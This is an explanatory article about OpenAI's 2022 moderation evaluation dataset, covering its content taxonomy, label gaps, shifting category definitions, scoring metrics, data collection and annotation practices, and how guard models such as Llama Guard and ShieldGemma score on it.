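# OpenAI's moderation evaluation dataset (Markov et al., 2023)

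## What the dataset contains and how its categories are defined

OpenAI's moderation evaluation dataset contains 1,680 short texts labeled for eight kinds of undesired content: sexual content, hate, violence, harassment, self-harm, and a severe form of each of the first three. OpenAI released it in August 2022 as the public test set for its moderation classifier, a model that scores a text for each category. Other researchers soon began using it to test guard models, which are language models that judge whether a chatbot's input or output is safe. Their papers often call it "OpenAI Mod" or "OpenAIMod". Researchers were still using the dataset in September 2026, when Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) ran four general-purpose language models on the full set for *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*.

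The dataset accompanies the paper *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov et al., 2023). Its first author was Todor Markov and its last was Lilian Weng, and the others were Chong Zhang, Sandhini Agarwal, Tyna Eloundou, Teddy Lee, Steven Adler and Angela Jiang. All eight worked at OpenAI. They posted a preprint in August 2022 and presented the paper at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2023. They give two reasons for wanting a classifier that detects undesired content. A company that offers a language model may want some assurance that the model will not produce text that the company's policies forbid. Its customers, who build products on the model, may need to control content in sensitive settings such as education, or may want to protect their brand.

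OpenAI offered the classifier through the Moderation endpoint, a free service that developers can query with a single call. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced the endpoint, the paper and the dataset on 10 August 2022. Inworld, an early customer, used the endpoint to keep its AI-driven virtual characters appropriate for their audiences.

Markov and colleagues built a test set from public data, using web pages from the Common Crawl archive and, according to the preprint, some model-generated text. OpenAI cared most about production traffic, meaning text that real users had sent through its services. It had also tested the classifier on such text, but Markov and colleagues could not share that test set for privacy and legal reasons, so they reported results on the public one and released it. The classifier's training data included production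 traffic selected through active learning, in which people use the current model to help choose which examples to label next, but the released file contains no production traffic.

The file is in a public repository that OpenAI created on 21 July 2022. As of January 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022) had not changed since 9 August 2022. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, alter, redistribute or sell the data, with no warranty from OpenAI.

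### The taxonomy

A content moderation taxonomy is a list of categories with definitions of what counts as a violation. Markov and colleagues designed one with five top-level categories. Three of these, sexual content, hate and violence, are divided into levels of severity, and each of the three has at least one level that is permitted.

| Category | Undesired | Not undesired |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual (S) | S3: involves minors. S2: depicts certain acts that could be illegal in real life. S1: erotic, but depicts nothing illegal | S0: non-erotic or contextualised, such as medical or sex-education material |
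| Hate (H) | H2: threatens a group or calls for violence against it. H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | H0.a: neutral mention of a group identity. H0.b: hate speech in context, such as a quotation with commentary |
| Violence (V) | V2: extremely graphic violence. V1: threats, or support for violence | V0: neutral depiction of violence in context |
| Self-harm (SH) | Graphic description of self-harm, or support for it | No separate level |
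| Harassment (HR) | Material for tormenting or annoying real individuals, or that makes harassment likelier | No separate level |

At level S2, "illegal" corresponds most closely to what is illegal in the United States. Markov et al. acknowledge that much of their data came from a US-centric context and that they designed the taxonomy to fit it.

The zero levels are for text that discusses a sensitive topic without violating the policy, such as a sex-education leaflet or a historian's account of a massacre. The paper includes an example related to hate from the classifier's training data: "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail." The sentence mentions a threat against a group, but its label for hate is 0 because the writer is warning against the threat.

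Text that fits a category can also be acceptable in context. The taxonomy classifies "I will kill you" as violence, but the authors acknowledge that the same words might be unobjectionable in a novel. Because the taxonomy has no general exemption for fiction, a writing tool and a school chat service would have reason to treat the same label differently.

Severity matters because the consequences of letting hateful content through differ. Markov and colleagues contrast a call to kill all members of an identity group with the claim that the group's members "are dishonest". Both are hateful, but a single yes-or-no label for hate would not record the difference in severity. The researchers also found that finer subcategories reduced disagreement and difficult borderline cases during labelling.

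The released data omits most of this detail. It has the same eight yes-or-no labels that the classifier predicts: the five top-level categories (S, H, V, SH, HR) and the most severe level of each of the three graded ones (S3, H2, V2). By the definitions, a text at level H2 should have a 1 for both H and H2, while a text at H1 should have a 1 for H and a 0 for H2. S1 and S2 texts should have identical labels, with a 1 for S and a 0 for S3. A quotation of hate speech (H0.b) and a text unrelated to hate both get a 0 for hate, so users can't use the labels to pick out the difficult permitted cases and test whether a model fails on them in particular.

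When the preprint appeared, the public endpoint did not yet return a score for harassment, one of the eight categories. The authors noted that the category was still being improved.

### The file and its missing labels

The dataset is a compressed text file. Each line is a record in JSON, a format that pairs field names with values, and contains one sample and its labels. A label of 1 means a violation and 0 means none. OpenAI states in the repository's README that if a category is absent from a record, its label is unknown.

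Take an invented record whose text is "People from Ruritania are dishonest", Ruritania being a fictional country. Next to the text, the record might carry these labels:

`"S": 0, "S3": 0, "H": 1, "H2": 0, "V": 0, "V2": 0`

H is 1 because the sentence is a derogatory stereotype about a nationality, and H2 is 0 because it contains no threat. The four labels for sexual content and violence are also 0, which means OpenAI judged that those categories don't apply. SH and HR are missing, so OpenAI provides no label for self-harm or harassment. A reader could correctly infer that the sentence has nothing to do with self-harm, but harassment is harder to judge because someone might well use the sentence to torment a Ruritanian neighbour.

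Missing labels cause more trouble when a researcher merges the eight categories into one verdict, safe or unsafe. The invented record is unsafe whatever its missing labels would have been, since a single 1 is enough. If H were 0, however, the record would have six zeros and two gaps, and nobody could say for certain whether it was safe. A program that fills the gaps with zeros would call it safe, and would count it as an error if a model flagged it. The convention has puzzled at least one user, basrah (2024), who opened a thread titled *What is the meaning of `None` in one of the category fields?* on a copy of the dataset at Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, and closed it the same day.

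The size of the test also depends on what counts as an item. Zhang and colleagues merge the categories and count each text as one item. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper about when an automated moderator should pass a decision to a human, counts each pair of a text and a label separately. That would give 13,440 items if every text had every label, but some labels are missing, so the actual number is lower. The same paper and the Hugging Face copy both describe the texts as English, but Markov and colleagues report that about 4% of their evaluation samples are non-English.

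### How OpenAI's definitions have changed

The category names have been stable since 2022, but their definitions have changed. The clearest example is violence, which OpenAI has defined in three different ways. In the paper, violence is content that "depicts or shows support for physical violence", with an exemption for neutral depictions in context. In the README from the same month, it is content that "promotes or glorifies violence or celebrates the suffering or humiliation of others". In OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a document for users of the current classifier dated 2 June, it is content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury".

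Read literally, the three wordings disagree about quite ordinary texts.

| Text | Paper (2022) | README (2022) | Developer document (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat: "I will kill you" | Violation (V1) | Unclear: the speaker threatens violence without glorifying it | Unclear: there is no injury yet to depict |
| A sober news report of a stabbing | No violation (V0) | No violation | Violation |
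| A post gloating over someone's public humiliation, with no violence in it | No violation | Violation | No violation |

The two 2022 wordings are supposed to describe the same labels in the same file, so the difference between them leaves some doubt about what a 1 for violence means. The annotators worked from longer instructions with many examples of borderline cases, but the repository contains only the data, the licence and the README. Under the 2026 wording, a text no longer has to support or celebrate anything; it only has to depict an injury. A model that applies this rule faithfully will flag the news report, which is an error under either 2022 wording. This is a policy mismatch, meaning that the tested model applies different rules from those behind the dataset's labels.

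Other categories have changed less. The README and the 2026 document define sexual content in identical words, covering text meant to arouse sexual excitement and excluding sex education and wellness. For graphic violence, the README requires "extreme graphic detail", while the later document requires only "graphic detail". Harassment used to concern individuals in real life and now includes harassing language towards any target. OpenAI also now specifies that hateful content about a group without protected status, such as chess players, is harassment rather than hate.

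The list has also grown to 13 categories in OpenAI's current guide to the service, and the evaluation set has labels for eight of them. The other five are threatening harassment, self-harm intent, self-harm instructions, "illicit" and "illicit/violent". OpenAI added the two illicit categories on 26 September 2024 with a new classifier built on GPT-4o, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). They cover advice or instructions for wrongdoing, such as "how to shoplift". A practical guide to shoplifting would get a 0 in every category of the 2022 taxonomy, so the evaluation set cannot measure whether a model catches this kind of request. Such requests are a large part of what people now want guard models to stop.

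This gap makes one of OpenAI's tables hard to interpret. The June 2026 document links to the released dataset as the classifier's public test set and gives a result for each of the 13 categories, but at least five of those results must be based on labels that are not in the released file.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC

Four measures recur in work on the dataset. All of them start from the fact that a moderation classifier returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and that someone has to choose a threshold above which a text is flagged. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly undesired. Recall is the share of truly undesired texts that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

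F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall but cannot get a high F1 unless most of the texts are undesired.

Suppose a classifier scores ten texts for hate, of which four are truly hateful. In order, its scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and the hateful texts are those at 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30. Three choices of threshold give these results:

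| Threshold | Texts flagged | Hateful texts among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

At a threshold of 0.85, the classifier flags no non-hateful texts but misses half of the hateful ones. At 0.50, it misses only one hateful text, but two of its five flags are wrong. A platform's users would notice the difference immediately, but the F1 is the same at both thresholds.

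AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not depend on choosing one threshold. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold is lowered. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at the rank of each truly undesired text. In the example, the hateful texts are at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7, where precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, so the average is 0.83. A perfect ranking would score 1, while a random ranking of many texts would score, on average, about the share of texts that are undesired, which is 0.4 in the example. An AUPRC of 0.6 is therefore weak where half the texts are undesired and strong where only a few in a hundred are, so AUPRC figures for different categories are not directly comparable.

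Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure when violations are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.96% accurate at detecting self-harm in those prompts, but its recall would be zero.

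## How OpenAI collected and labelled the data

OpenAI labelled a large and growing collection of text to train its moderation classifier, and the 1,680 texts of the evaluation set to test it. Markov and colleagues explain at length how they gathered the training data, partly through active learning on production traffic, but say very little about how they put together the evaluation set. None of the released texts came from production traffic, although a reader can easily assume that OpenAI gathered them in the same way as the training data, because the same paper describes both.

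### Where the 1,680 texts came from

OpenAI has described the source of the texts in slightly different ways. It mentions model-generated text only in a footnote to the preprint. In the published AAAI version, the same footnote gives only the repository's address, and the main text refers to publicly available data. In its August 2022 announcement, OpenAI mentions only Common Crawl. Later users have followed one description or another. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's paper on its family of guard models, gives Common Crawl as the source. *GSPR* (2025), a paper on guard models that reason about safety policies, describes a combination of human annotations and model-generated data.

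These accounts are compatible if most but not all of the set is web text. The file does not mark which texts a model wrote, so nobody outside OpenAI can count them. OpenAI generated training examples of self-harm and graphic violence because it had trouble finding public datasets for them. If it did the same for the evaluation set, the generated texts would be concentrated in those two categories, and a score for self-harm would partly measure how well a system recognises self-harm posts written by a language model.

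Markov and colleagues do not report how they chose the 1,680 texts either, but they almost certainly enriched the set with undesired text rather than drawing it at random from the web. *GSPR* lists 1,142 safe and 415 unsafe texts from the set. Depending on how the other 123 are labelled, between 25% and 32% of the full set is unsafe, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of OpenAI's own traffic. OpenAI might have run an early classifier over web pages and kept many of the high-scoring ones, in which case the set would contain few violations of the kinds that the classifier missed. It might also have searched for keywords, which would favour blunt language over coded insults. Users of the dataset cannot rule out either bias without knowing how the texts were selected.

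The paper and the repository also don't state how many people labelled each text or how often they agreed. Other teams have reported such details for their own data. For *ShieldGemma*, Google sent each text to three raters and took the majority vote. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that two annotators each labelled every post in ModerationBench, a set of posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 of the randomly chosen posts, settled 21 by discussion and left 10 to a third person. They disagreed on 163 posts in the subset that Bluesky had moderated and on none in the subset of safe posts. Most of the disputes were about rudeness, intolerance and threats, which overlap heavily with harassment, hate and violence in OpenAI's taxonomy.

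In the preprint, Markov and colleagues discuss annotator disagreement in general terms. They cite a study by Waseem in which the authors, amateurs and expert annotators agreed on only 14% of hate-speech labels, and they warn that a majority vote can erase the views of minorities. They give no agreement figure for their own labels, so when a model contradicts a label in the evaluation set, a researcher cannot look up whether OpenAI's annotators were unanimous.

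### Finding rare texts in production traffic

The main difficulty in collecting training data was that harmful content was rare. Hateful content with threats, which was even rarer than self-harm content, appeared in 0.017% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled. At that rate, annotators would have had to read nearly 600,000 random prompts to collect 100 examples. Public datasets were not enough on their own, because they follow other taxonomies and differ from production text. OpenAI therefore used its classifier to look for useful examples, and repeated the process as the classifier improved.

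Each cycle began with a large random batch of production text. OpenAI masked any personal information and had the latest classifier score every text in every category. Three selection rules then ran in parallel on the batch:

- Random sampling kept part of the training data representative of real traffic.
- Sampling among texts that scored above a threshold in a category gathered likely violations.
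- Uncertainty sampling took the texts whose scores were closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least sure.

Suppose the classifier gives an explicit racist insult a score of 0.97 for hate, an ironic remark about immigrants 0.52, and an insult in coded language 0.04. The threshold rule can select the explicit insult. The uncertainty rule can select the ironic remark, and a human label for it is very useful because the classifier was unsure. Only random sampling can select the coded insult, and it rarely will, so the classifier could keep missing such insults through many rounds of active learning.

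To increase variety, OpenAI then pooled the selected texts and re-weighted them by their metadata, with a sampling weight proportional to the square root of the sample count. Markov and colleagues do not name the metadata. If it identified the customer that a text came from, a customer with 10,000 texts would get a weight of 100 and a customer with 100 texts a weight of 10, so the larger one would supply ten times as much training text instead of a hundred times as much. The team did not try diversity sampling proper, which selects texts that differ from one another, because it lacked the computing power. It changed the mix of selection rules over time, as traffic shifted and as particular categories needed work.

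Collecting and labelling the data depended on reading customers' text. OpenAI says it obtained consent from every customer whose data it used to train the classifier, and that customers could opt out.

Markov and colleagues tested how much the selection rules helped by comparing active learning with random sampling. For each method, they started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds they trained a classifier, scored 500,000 production texts with it, chose about 2,000 of those for labelling and added them to the training set. They measured each classifier on the same 5,500 or so production texts. The two methods produced very different training data. The last two columns below are the reported rates applied to 6,000 labels.

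| Category | Rate, random sampling | Rate, active learning | Texts in 6,000, random | Texts in 6,000, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual (S) | 1.49% | 25.53% | 89 | 1,532 |
| Hate (H) | 0.17% | 3.09% | 10 | 185 |
| Violence (V) | 0.48% | 9.92% | 29 | 595 |
| Harassment (HR) | 0.55% | 6.41% | 33 | 385 |
| Self-harm (SH) | 0.09% | 1.85% | 5 | 111 |
| Sexual, minors (S3) | 0.24% | 2.42% | 14 | 145 |
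| Hate, threatening (H2) | 0.03% | 0.67% | 2 | 40 |
| Violence, graphic (V2) | 0.25% | 4.27% | 15 | 256 |
| Any undesired label | 3.4% | about 40% | 206 | about 2,430 |

With random sampling, three rounds of labelling would yield about two hateful threats, too few for a classifier to learn the category. Active learning would yield about 40 for the same human effort. It also improved AUPRC more than random sampling did in every category, and the authors report a gain of up to tenfold for rare categories.

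The paper's headline figure is that active learning captures up to 22 times as much undesired content as random sampling. That ratio is for hateful threats and is probably based on only about two texts in the random sample. One more would have cut it to about 13. The ratio of 17 for sexual content is based on far more texts, so it is much more reliable. The measured improvement for hateful threats is uncertain for a similar reason. Markov and colleagues do not explain how they chose the validation texts, and a random draw of 5,500 production texts would contain only one or two hateful threats, too few for a meaningful AUPRC. The general finding does not depend on these details, since active learning found at least ten times as much undesired text in all eight categories.

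### Checking the labels

To help people label the selected texts correctly, OpenAI held regular calibration sessions, where the team reviewed texts that were ambiguous or that the outside annotators and OpenAI's own auditors had labelled differently. It then rewrote the annotators' instructions to settle these cases.

The auditors also checked samples of finished work. Markov and colleagues chose not to measure how often auditors and annotators agreed on random texts, because that rate is a form of accuracy, and violations are so rare that it can be high even if the annotators miss all of them.

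OpenAI drew 20 texts for each category: 10 that annotators had labelled undesired and 10 that the classifier gave a probability above 50% of being undesired. The auditors labelled all 20, and OpenAI computed the annotators' F1 score, treating the auditors' labels as correct. Auditing the first 10 reveals texts that annotators wrongly marked as undesired. The other 10 give an estimate of recall because they include likely violations that annotators may have labelled safe.

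Suppose the auditors confirm 9 of the first 10 labels. Among the 10 high-scoring texts, they find 8 violations, 5 of which the annotators had caught, and both agree that the other 2 texts are safe. The annotators then have 14 correct detections, 1 false alarm and 3 misses, which gives a precision of 14/15 (0.93), a recall of 14/17 (0.82) and an F1 of about 0.88. OpenAI used separate figures for each category to identify where annotators needed retraining. The recall estimate is too high, however, because a violation that both the annotator and the classifier missed would not appear in either group of 10.

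OpenAI also checked for errors already in the training data. It periodically split the data in two, trained a model on each half and had each model score the half it had not seen, because a model can memorise a wrong label from its own training data and reproduce it. OpenAI flagged the texts where the prediction contradicted the label. Auditors examined a random portion of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of that portion was mislabelled, annotators labelled all the flagged texts again. This threshold can leave many errors uncorrected. If auditors examined 100 of 1,000 flagged texts and found 29 errors, the rule would not require relabelling, although about 260 of the other 900 would probably be wrong too.

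Markov and colleagues describe applying the split-data check to the training data. They do not report whether the evaluation set went through it or the audits. Their training data included Common Crawl pages labelled by OpenAI's annotators, so the same people may well have labelled the evaluation set under the same instructions.

### Synthetic text and identity terms

Active learning needs a first classifier, and OpenAI had little data to train one on for self-harm and graphic violence. It therefore wrote templates for GPT-3, its large language model at the time, and filled them with random details to vary the generated texts. One published template asks for an online forum post about someone's self-harm, told by a teenage friend of that person, with some spelling errors. The post must contain the word "camera" and avoid the phrase "self-harm", presumably to keep the classifier from relying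 on that phrase alone. For subcategories that stayed rare after several rounds of active learning, OpenAI showed GPT-3 existing violations, asked for more like them and sent the results to annotators.

Labelling these texts was worth the effort. The classifier got worse when the team added twice as much generated text as it had existing training data, with labels inferred only from the prompts.

OpenAI used a different kind of synthetic text to reduce counterfactual bias, in which a classifier rates a text differently because it names a different group. Early versions of the classifier had learned to treat the name of a group as evidence of hate. They rated "black women." as hateful with high confidence. They were also likely to flag "all immigrants.", because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase were hateful.

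The remedy was a set of sentences built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". With a demographic group as the subject, the sentence counted as hateful. With an object such as a black blanket, it counted as safe. The classifier therefore saw the same negative adjectives in both kinds of sentence, and the same colour word too, and had to learn that hate depends on the combination. After Markov and colleagues added 69,000 curated examples, AUPRC for hate on production traffic rose from 0.417 to 0.551. Results for other categories were mixed, and labelled production text did more for most of them:

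| Category | Public data only (about 90,000 texts) | With 69,000 synthetic texts added | With 60,000 production texts added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hate, threatening | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Sexual, minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Violence, graphic | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

AUPRC for self-harm barely changed until OpenAI added real traffic to the training data, and AUPRC for graphic violence fell with the synthetic texts before it rose. Domain adversarial training, which pushes a classifier to represent public and production text in similar ways, could recover part of the difference without labelled production texts. With 100,000 unlabelled production texts, it raised the public-data classifier's AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the training set included labelled production texts, the method added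 almost nothing to AUPRC for self-harm and slightly lowered it for hate. These results are a strong reason for a company that wants to moderate its own service to label its own traffic.

The curated sentences reduced the bias but did not remove it. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" the sexual content score. *Watching the Watchers* (2024), an audit of commercial moderation services including OpenAI's, found that all of them tended to flag too much speech about people of colour and LGBTQ+ people. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five widely used services and found that they relied heavily on identity terms. The services flagged counter-speech and neutral descriptions that named a group, and missed hate that used coded language instead. In its 2026 document for developers, OpenAI repeats the warning about bias for the current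 classifier, but the improvement it cites is still the one from 0.417 to 0.551, which it measured on an earlier version.

### The people who labelled the text

OpenAI hired its annotators through data vendors, which Markov and colleagues do not name. According to the preprint, counsellors vetted the annotators and told them about the risks before they opted in, the vendors provided mental health support, and annotators could leave at any time.

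Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, gave a much harsher account of one such vendor, Sama, a San Francisco firm with staff in Kenya. The TIME investigation drew on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four workers. OpenAI signed three contracts in late 2021 for Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen people did the work, split into one team for each subject.

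The workers and Sama disagree about the working conditions. Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. Perrigo reported take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour, and Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. All four workers said the texts had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could get one-to-one counselling and refuse tasks without penalty. Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions* records that four people petitioned Kenya's government to investigate conditions under the contract.

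Perrigo also describes a text that was hard to label, the kind of case calibration sessions are meant to settle. In March 2022 a worker had to classify a story in which a character is raped and later seems to respond willingly. The worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether this counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment.

OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it eventually built into ChatGPT. Sama delivered its last batch of labels in March 2022, five months before OpenAI released the evaluation set. Given those dates, Sama's workers could have labelled some of the set's 1,680 texts, but Perrigo does not mention the set, and it is not known whether they did.

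A year after the release, OpenAI proposed to give much of this work to a language model. *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a method in which policy experts label a small number of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same ones from the written policy without seeing the experts' answers. The experts study the disagreements, clarify the policy and repeat the process until they are satisfied. GPT-4's labels can then train a smaller classifier. OpenAI expected faster policy changes and less distress for human moderators. However, its 2026 document for developers still lists expert annotation among the sources of the current classifier's training data.

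## How systems are scored on the dataset and what they achieved

Researchers either compute a separate result for each category in the evaluation set, as OpenAI did in 2022, or merge the categories and test only whether a system can tell unsafe texts from safe ones. Most later work merges them because guard models use their own taxonomies, which rarely match OpenAI's category by category.

### Scores for each category

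OpenAI's 2022 classifier was a small GPT model with eight output heads, each scoring one category. Markov and colleagues computed an AUPRC for each head and compared the results with those of Perspective API, a Google service that scores online comments for toxicity. The last column of the table gives the figures OpenAI published in June 2026 for omni-moderation, the newer classifier behind its Moderation API.

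| Category | Perspective API (2022) | OpenAI's classifier (2022) | Omni-moderation (published 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual (S) | 0.871* | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Hate (H) | 0.691 | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Violence (V) | 0.520 | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Harassment (HR) | 0.390* | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Self-harm (SH) | – | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Sexual, minors (S3) | – | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate, threatening (H2) | – | 0.727 | 0.711 |
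| Violence, graphic (V2) | – | 0.606 | 0.822 |

An asterisk means that Perspective had no exact equivalent for the category, so Markov and colleagues used an approximate match, and they say this comparison is not fair. They do not name the Perspective scores they used. Four categories had no counterpart. In the remaining two, hate and violence, OpenAI's classifier scored higher by about 0.11 and 0.22 respectively.

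Even in those two categories, OpenAI had an advantage because it had trained its classifier on the taxonomy behind the test labels. Markov and colleagues call the result unsurprising for that reason, and their other tests support this explanation. On comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective, Perspective did better in four of five categories, although three of those four were again approximate matches. Results on two hate speech datasets that OpenAI had not trained on, one from Twitter and one from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, are better evidence that its classifier was good at detecting hate. It scored 0.647 on the Twitter data, against Perspective's 0.596, and 0.905 on the Stormfront data, against Perspective's 0.875.

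Omni-moderation appears to be much better than the 2022 classifier at detecting harassment and graphic violence, scoring more than 0.2 higher on both, and very slightly worse at detecting sexual content, hate and threatening hate. The comparison is uncertain because at least five of OpenAI's 13 results must use labels that aren't in the released file. OpenAI also mentions several other public datasets without specifying which data each figure came from.

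OpenAI may have relabelled the old texts under its newer definitions. That would help explain why the AUPRC for violence rose from 0.737 to 0.875, when a classifier that followed the newer, broader definition should lose precision against the 2022 labels. But a better classifier might have gained that much without relabelling. The figures are also older than the document, since OpenAI ran the evaluations for the classifier's release in September 2024.

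### One verdict for each text

Researchers merge the categories by counting a text as unsafe if it has a 1 in any of them. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) lists 522 unsafe texts and 1,158 safe ones. These add up to all 1,680 texts in the dataset, so texts with missing labels and no 1 must have been counted as safe.

*PolyGuard* (2025), a paper on a multilingual guard model, applies the same rule but names only seven of the eight categories, omitting graphic violence. This should make little difference, because a graphically violent text should also have a 1 for violence. Leaving out texts, as *GSPR* did with 123 of them, matters more. If *GSPR* merged the labels in the same way, 107 of those texts were unsafe.

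The class balance sets a floor for each measure. Suppose a system flags every text. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 522/1,680, or 0.311, so:

F1 = 2 × 0.311 × 1 / (0.311 + 1) ≈ 0.47

Flagging a random half of the texts keeps precision at about 0.31 but lowers recall to 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.38. Random scores give an expected AUPRC of about 0.31, which serves as the baseline for that metric. An F1 of 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds, since a system that can't recognise harm can reach about 0.47 by flagging every text.

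The system's output needs merging too. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, described the method that many later papers adopted. If a classifier gives text *i* a score ŷ for each of its *n* categories, the overall score is the highest of them:

ŷᵢ = max(ŷ₁,ᵢ, ŷ₂,ᵢ, …, ŷₙ,ᵢ)

A text's overall score is its highest category score, so a text that scores 0.20 for hate, 0.65 for harassment and 0.30 for violence gets 0.65. The categories are the classifier's own, and the highest-scoring one doesn't have to match OpenAI's label. If OpenAI labelled the text as hate only, a high score for harassment still counts as a correct detection. This lets researchers compare systems whose taxonomies differ, but it can penalise a system for a category that OpenAI's taxonomy lacks. Perspective has a score for profanity, for example, so a harmless text full of swearing may get a high overall score.

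Inan and colleagues also describe two ways to score systems on a single category. The 1-vs-all method treats texts in the chosen category as positives and all other texts as negatives, including those that violate a different category. The 1-vs-benign method drops texts that violate other categories and uses only safe texts as negatives.

The choice between 1-vs-all and 1-vs-benign can change a classifier's score greatly. For example, suppose a set of ten texts has two that are hateful, three that are violent and five that are safe, and a classifier gives the violent texts the highest hate scores, followed by the hateful texts and then the safe ones. Under 1-vs-all, the hateful texts rank fourth and fifth, where precision is 1/4 and 2/5, so the AUPRC is about 0.33. 1-vs-benign excludes the violent texts, so the hateful ones rank first and second and the AUPRC is 1. Inan and colleagues acknowledge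 that 1-vs-benign can give optimistic results because it removes difficult negatives. They used it for commercial services tested outside those services' own taxonomies, and used the stricter 1-vs-all for Llama Guard, which they could instruct to look for one category at a time.

### Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard

Llama Guard was Meta's first guard model, and later papers followed its December 2023 paper in how they used OpenAI's dataset as a benchmark. Meta trained the model on about 10,500 prompts and chatbot responses that its own red team had labelled under six categories, including weapons, drugs and criminal planning. The model receives a list of categories and the text, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Its score is the probability of that first word.

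Llama Guard takes the list of categories as part of its input, so Inan and colleagues could test how well it adapted to OpenAI's taxonomy without further training. With its own six categories, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.837. Replacing them with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions raised the AUPRC to 0.847. Adding two to four examples for each category, including safe texts that were easy to mistake for violations, raised it to 0.872. OpenAI's own service scored 0.856 and Perspective 0.787.

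Llama Guard, which Meta had trained on a different taxonomy, narrowly beat OpenAI's classifier on OpenAI's test set, and the examples helped it more than the definitions did. The gap was far larger on Meta's test set, where Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 and OpenAI's service had 0.764. Much of that gap probably arose because OpenAI's service had no category for weapons or drugs at the time. Its AUPRC on Meta's prompts about them was below 0.1.

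Llama Guard scored lower on individual categories in OpenAI's dataset than it did overall, partly because its taxonomy combined violence and hate and had no specific guidance on harassment, graphic violence or sexual content about minors.

Google's *ShieldGemma* followed in 2024 with models of three sizes. Its team asked the models about each of OpenAI's categories, using OpenAI's definitions, and took the highest probability as the score. Web pages resemble neither a user's request nor a chatbot's answer, so the team chose to present each one as a chatbot's answer to an empty prompt. The middle model, with 9 billion parameters, did best, with an AUPRC of 0.907 and an F1 of 0.821. The largest, with 27 billion, scored 0.886 and 0.805.

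Those F1 scores are "optimal", meaning the team used whichever threshold gave the highest F1 on the test itself. A company deploying the model has to choose a threshold in advance and will usually do somewhat worse. The ShieldGemma table also includes systems that return only a yes or no, which have no threshold to tune. Of these, *WildGuard* (2024), a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored an F1 of 0.721, and GPT-4 scored 0.705.

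### Results since October 2025

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) used the dataset to test gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that read a written policy and reason about whether a text violates it. Both models had an F1 of 82.9%. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 82.8%, a difference OpenAI describes as not statistically significant, and its general model gpt-5-thinking scored 79.8%. The two gpt-oss models that OpenAI trained further to make the safeguard versions scored 80.4% and 78.7%, so the extra training added 2.5 and 4.2 points.

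OpenAI gave the models its current internal policies instead of the 2022 taxonomy, and adapted one policy to account for changes since 2022. It does not publish the wording or explain how it combined the policies into one score, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly.

The same report includes a harder internal test, in which a model must classify a text correctly under several policies at once. The Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger safeguard model 46.3% and gpt-oss-120b 32.5%. The three models' scores differ by at most 2.5 points on the 2022 set but by almost 20 on the internal test. OpenAI also notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so 82.9% may not be the highest achievable score.

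The broadest recent comparison of guard models comes from Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, who ran 13 of them on the set. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, works in an unusual way. It hides some of the words in a text and estimates how likely the original words are, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The score is the difference:

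score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

If the score is above zero, the model flags the text. The reconstruction method improved AUPRC on OpenAI's set to 0.857, from 0.816 when Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict the verdict directly. Since the model, texts and labels were the same in both runs, this is better evidence for the method than a comparison with another team's model would be.

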